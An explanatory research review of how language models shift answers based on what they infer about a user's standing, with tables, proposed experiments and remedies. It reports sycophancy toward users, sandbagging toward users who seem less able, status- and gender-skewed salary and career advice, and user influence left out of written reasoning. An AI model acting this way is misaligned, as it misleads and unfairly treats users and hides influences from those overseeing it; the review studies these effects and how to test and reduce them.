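An assistant that remembers past conversations with a user has more evidence about the user's standing, which could increase sycophancy. Jain and colleagues tested this with two weeks of conversations from each of 38 American students. They gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

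The table shows how often this happened without context, and how the rate changed when the model received the student's conversations or a memory profile summarising them.

| Model | Without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
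| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

These increases are not good evidence that the models were responding to particular traits. The prompt that supplied the memory profile also included an instruction to personalise the reply, which could explain much of the increase. Unrelated conversations containing nothing about the student also raised the rate, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Understanding a student's personality more accurately was not associated with more sycophantic advice in the two models where the researchers measured this.

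To isolate the effect of inferred standing, a researcher needs two memory profiles that have the same length and the same instruction about personalisation, but differ in one comparison. One profile could record that the user "usually finishes assignments before classmates", and the other that the user usually finishes after them.

### Poorer answers for users who seem less able

Chen and colleagues cite early work suggesting that models may give worse answers to users who seem less educated, a behaviour called sandbagging. To test for it, a researcher can ask the same question with "I'm the quickest in my class at this" and with "I'm the slowest in my class at this". Accuracy, completeness and reading difficulty need separate scores, because a shorter reply may still contain everything the user needs. Graders who cannot see the user's comparison can score completeness by checking each reply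 against a list of necessary facts and options.

In a further version, the user makes no comparison but asks for a plain explanation. This shows how much detail replies normally lose when they are simplified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replies contain 9 of 10 necessary points by default, 8 when the user asks for plain language and 5 when the user claims to be the slowest. The drop from 8 to 5 would be hard to defend as simplification.

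Experiments from August 2026 show that an inferred attribute can have large effects on salary advice. Steering Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-2-7B towards higher socioeconomic status raised their recommended salaries by 141 percent. The small models also recommended higher salaries to men, and used less motivational language when a woman asked whether she should apply for a job.

In one test of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, one user mentioned Aspen and boarding school over several turns, while another mentioned double shifts and an apartment that was hard to heat. Both then asked the same salary question. Gemini suggested around $147,500 to the first user and $145,000 to the second, but later estimated their incomes at roughly $800,000 to $1 million and about $85,000, respectively. Claude showed a similar pattern. GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income, though it named Aspen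 and boarding school as clues.

The same models did adapt their recommendations for books and holidays. They suggested more romance novels when the request was cheerful and included an emoji, and more science fiction and thrillers when it was blunt. The models may have learned to use inferred traits where this would look like personalisation, but not where it would look like discrimination. The emoji could also have affected the choice of book without any inference about the user's gender.

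These results do not establish that larger models use inferred status less than small ones do. The small models' activations were steered directly, while the larger models received only ordinary text. A fair comparison would give the same conversations to all six models.

A large commercial model's career advice can still depend on traits it infers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked GPT-5 to choose between stereotypically male and female jobs for users whose saved memory mentioned a favourite sport. It recommended the male job 82.7 percent of the time when the sport was associated with men and 62.5 percent when it was associated with women. Yet it refused more than 98 percent of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". A test that states the trait could therefore miss an effect that appears when the model infers it.

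### Influence that the reasoning does not mention

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, including 70 prominent people in AI. With the prominent group, Claude Sonnet 5 was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would do. The drop was 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded AI replies 0.11 points lower out of 10 for the prominent group, so recognizing a user does not always lead to a more flattering answer. Reading a model's written reasoning is not a reliable way to find these effects.

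The reasoning explicitly mentioned a recognisable user in only 0.84 percent of the trials the researchers checked. For Sonnet, they could read only summaries of the reasoning, so the true rate may be higher. In a comparison of 24 models, the latest GPT and Claude models mentioned the user's identity in less than 3 percent of cases, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 63 percent.

A model may leave the user out of its written reasoning without deliberately concealing the user's influence. The change in confidence persisted when the researchers turned reasoning off, so at least part of it did not depend on written reasoning. Stating only that the user worked in AI alignment led to more mentions of the user in the reasoning, and its effects weakened much more when reasoning was off. A stated comparison, such as "I know more than my professor", might also show up in the reasoning, while standing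 inferred from writing style might not.

### Linking the reply to a score

If the model's reply changes between two prompts, the wording matters, but this doesn't show that the model used a score. If the model did use one, the effect should grow with the inferred gap between the user and other people, even when the user's own words stay the same.

The earlier test, in which the user splits two results with Ana while Ana's record against Ben varies, can be adapted for this. Adding a version with an even record gives the user reference scores of −1.10, 0 and +1.10 relative to Ben, without a prior. If q is the chance that the model adopts the user's suggested answer and s is that score, a simple model is

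log(q/(1 − q)) = a + βs

Suppose q is 25 percent in the lowest version and 50 percent in the highest. The log-odds rise by 1.10 over a score difference of 2.20, so β is 0.5, and the formula predicts about 37 percent for the middle version. A jump that appears only when Ana has a winning record would suggest that q depends on her record rather than on a graded score. The model's estimate of the user's score may differ from the reference score, so the researcher can repeat the analysis with the probe's reading in place of s.

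If the model relies on this score, erasing its direction should bring β close to zero. The user's suggestion should still have some influence, because it is evidence regardless of the user's standing. Erasing a random direction, or one for an unrelated trait, should barely change β. The same approach works for the user's advantage in disputes and for the number of necessary points in an explanation.

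Nobody has yet run this complete test on comparisons between people. Holmov and colleagues ran a nearly complete version with harmful requests. A prompt's position along their direction for benign intent predicted refusal with 88 percent accuracy. But the requests differed, and how obviously harmful each one was could have affected both its position and whether the model refused it. The steering result described earlier is stronger evidence because the requests stayed the same.

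For each medical question, Joswin and colleagues subtracted a model's activations without a physician's hint from its activations with one. Adding that difference back to the same question without the hint switched 63 to 82 percent of answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average difference across questions instead switched at most 7 percent, no better than a random vector. They conclude that the effect of authority is tied to the particular question, which would rule out a simple fix.

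That conclusion may be too strong. Each difference also includes a push towards a particular letter, and pushes towards A, B, C and D could cancel out in the average. The activations also came from the end of the prompt, in a late layer where the answer was already changing. A direction for the person's rank might still exist earlier, at the words describing that person. To test this, a researcher would need to train a probe there and erase its direction before the model chooses a letter.

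### Remedies

**Showing and editing the inference.** Chen and colleagues tried their dashboard with 19 people, most of them students or researchers. Participants appreciated seeing the model's estimates, which helped them notice biased replies and gave them a greater sense of control. This suggests that people like the tool, but not that it makes answers more accurate. A user who sets "expert" to 100 percent could make the model more deferential. Designers of a dashboard for comparisons would also need to consider third parties, because it would show Marek's score to his colleague but not to Marek.

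Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to rate assumptions such as "the user is seeking validation". They trained probes to predict those ratings, then steered two Llama models along the probes' directions. Reducing the assumption that a user wanted validation or emotional support made replies less validating, and stronger steering had larger effects. Reply quality scores from a separate model fell by at most about 10 percent over the main range of steering strengths. Steering directly against sycophancy cut those scores by more than half in the worst case.

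The method had weaker and less consistent effects on factual errors. Steering towards the assumption that the user wanted objectivity also made replies less direct, contrary to what the researchers expected. Steering requires access to a model's activations, so ordinary users of a commercial assistant can't apply it.

System prompts that tell a model not to defer reduce social sycophancy only partially, according to *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026). In Shapira and colleagues' tests, prompts against deferring to the user also made models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. A similar trade-off appears between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and a credible source's 27 percent, while Sonnet 5 did so 78 and 98 percent of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 also missed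 useful corrections by deferring less.

Specific instructions may work better for narrow tasks. Zhong and colleagues tested four detailed grading rubrics, and three of them closed the gap between the grades models gave recognised and ordinary users. Asking the model to be more objective only narrowed the gap. An employer using an assistant to assess work could adopt such a rubric and also remove the names.

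*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* proposes training models to be less sycophantic, which would avoid the need to steer every reply. Trained models should still accept good evidence, so developers need to test them with both right and wrong suggestions. Using a larger model is not enough by itself. In Seo and colleagues' tests, larger models resisted wrong suggestions better than smaller ones but were no better at recovering from their own errors when the user suggested a wrong answer.

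Training data may also teach models the wrong expectations about users. Cheng and colleagues showed two groups of people messages that implicitly sought reassurance. One group saw the messages as addressed to another person, and chose emotional support or reassurance as the main aim 94 percent of the time. The other group imagined sending them to an AI system, and expected such support 58 percent of the time. Part of this gap may reflect low expectations of AI, because the first group was asked what the writer wanted and the second what they would expect to receive.

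Developers could also train models to disclose when an inference about the user affected a reply. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* warns that this could produce stock phrases instead of accurate disclosures. To check a disclosure such as "I simplified this because you said you were new to statistics", a researcher can remove the user's statement from the prompt and see whether the explanation becomes more detailed.
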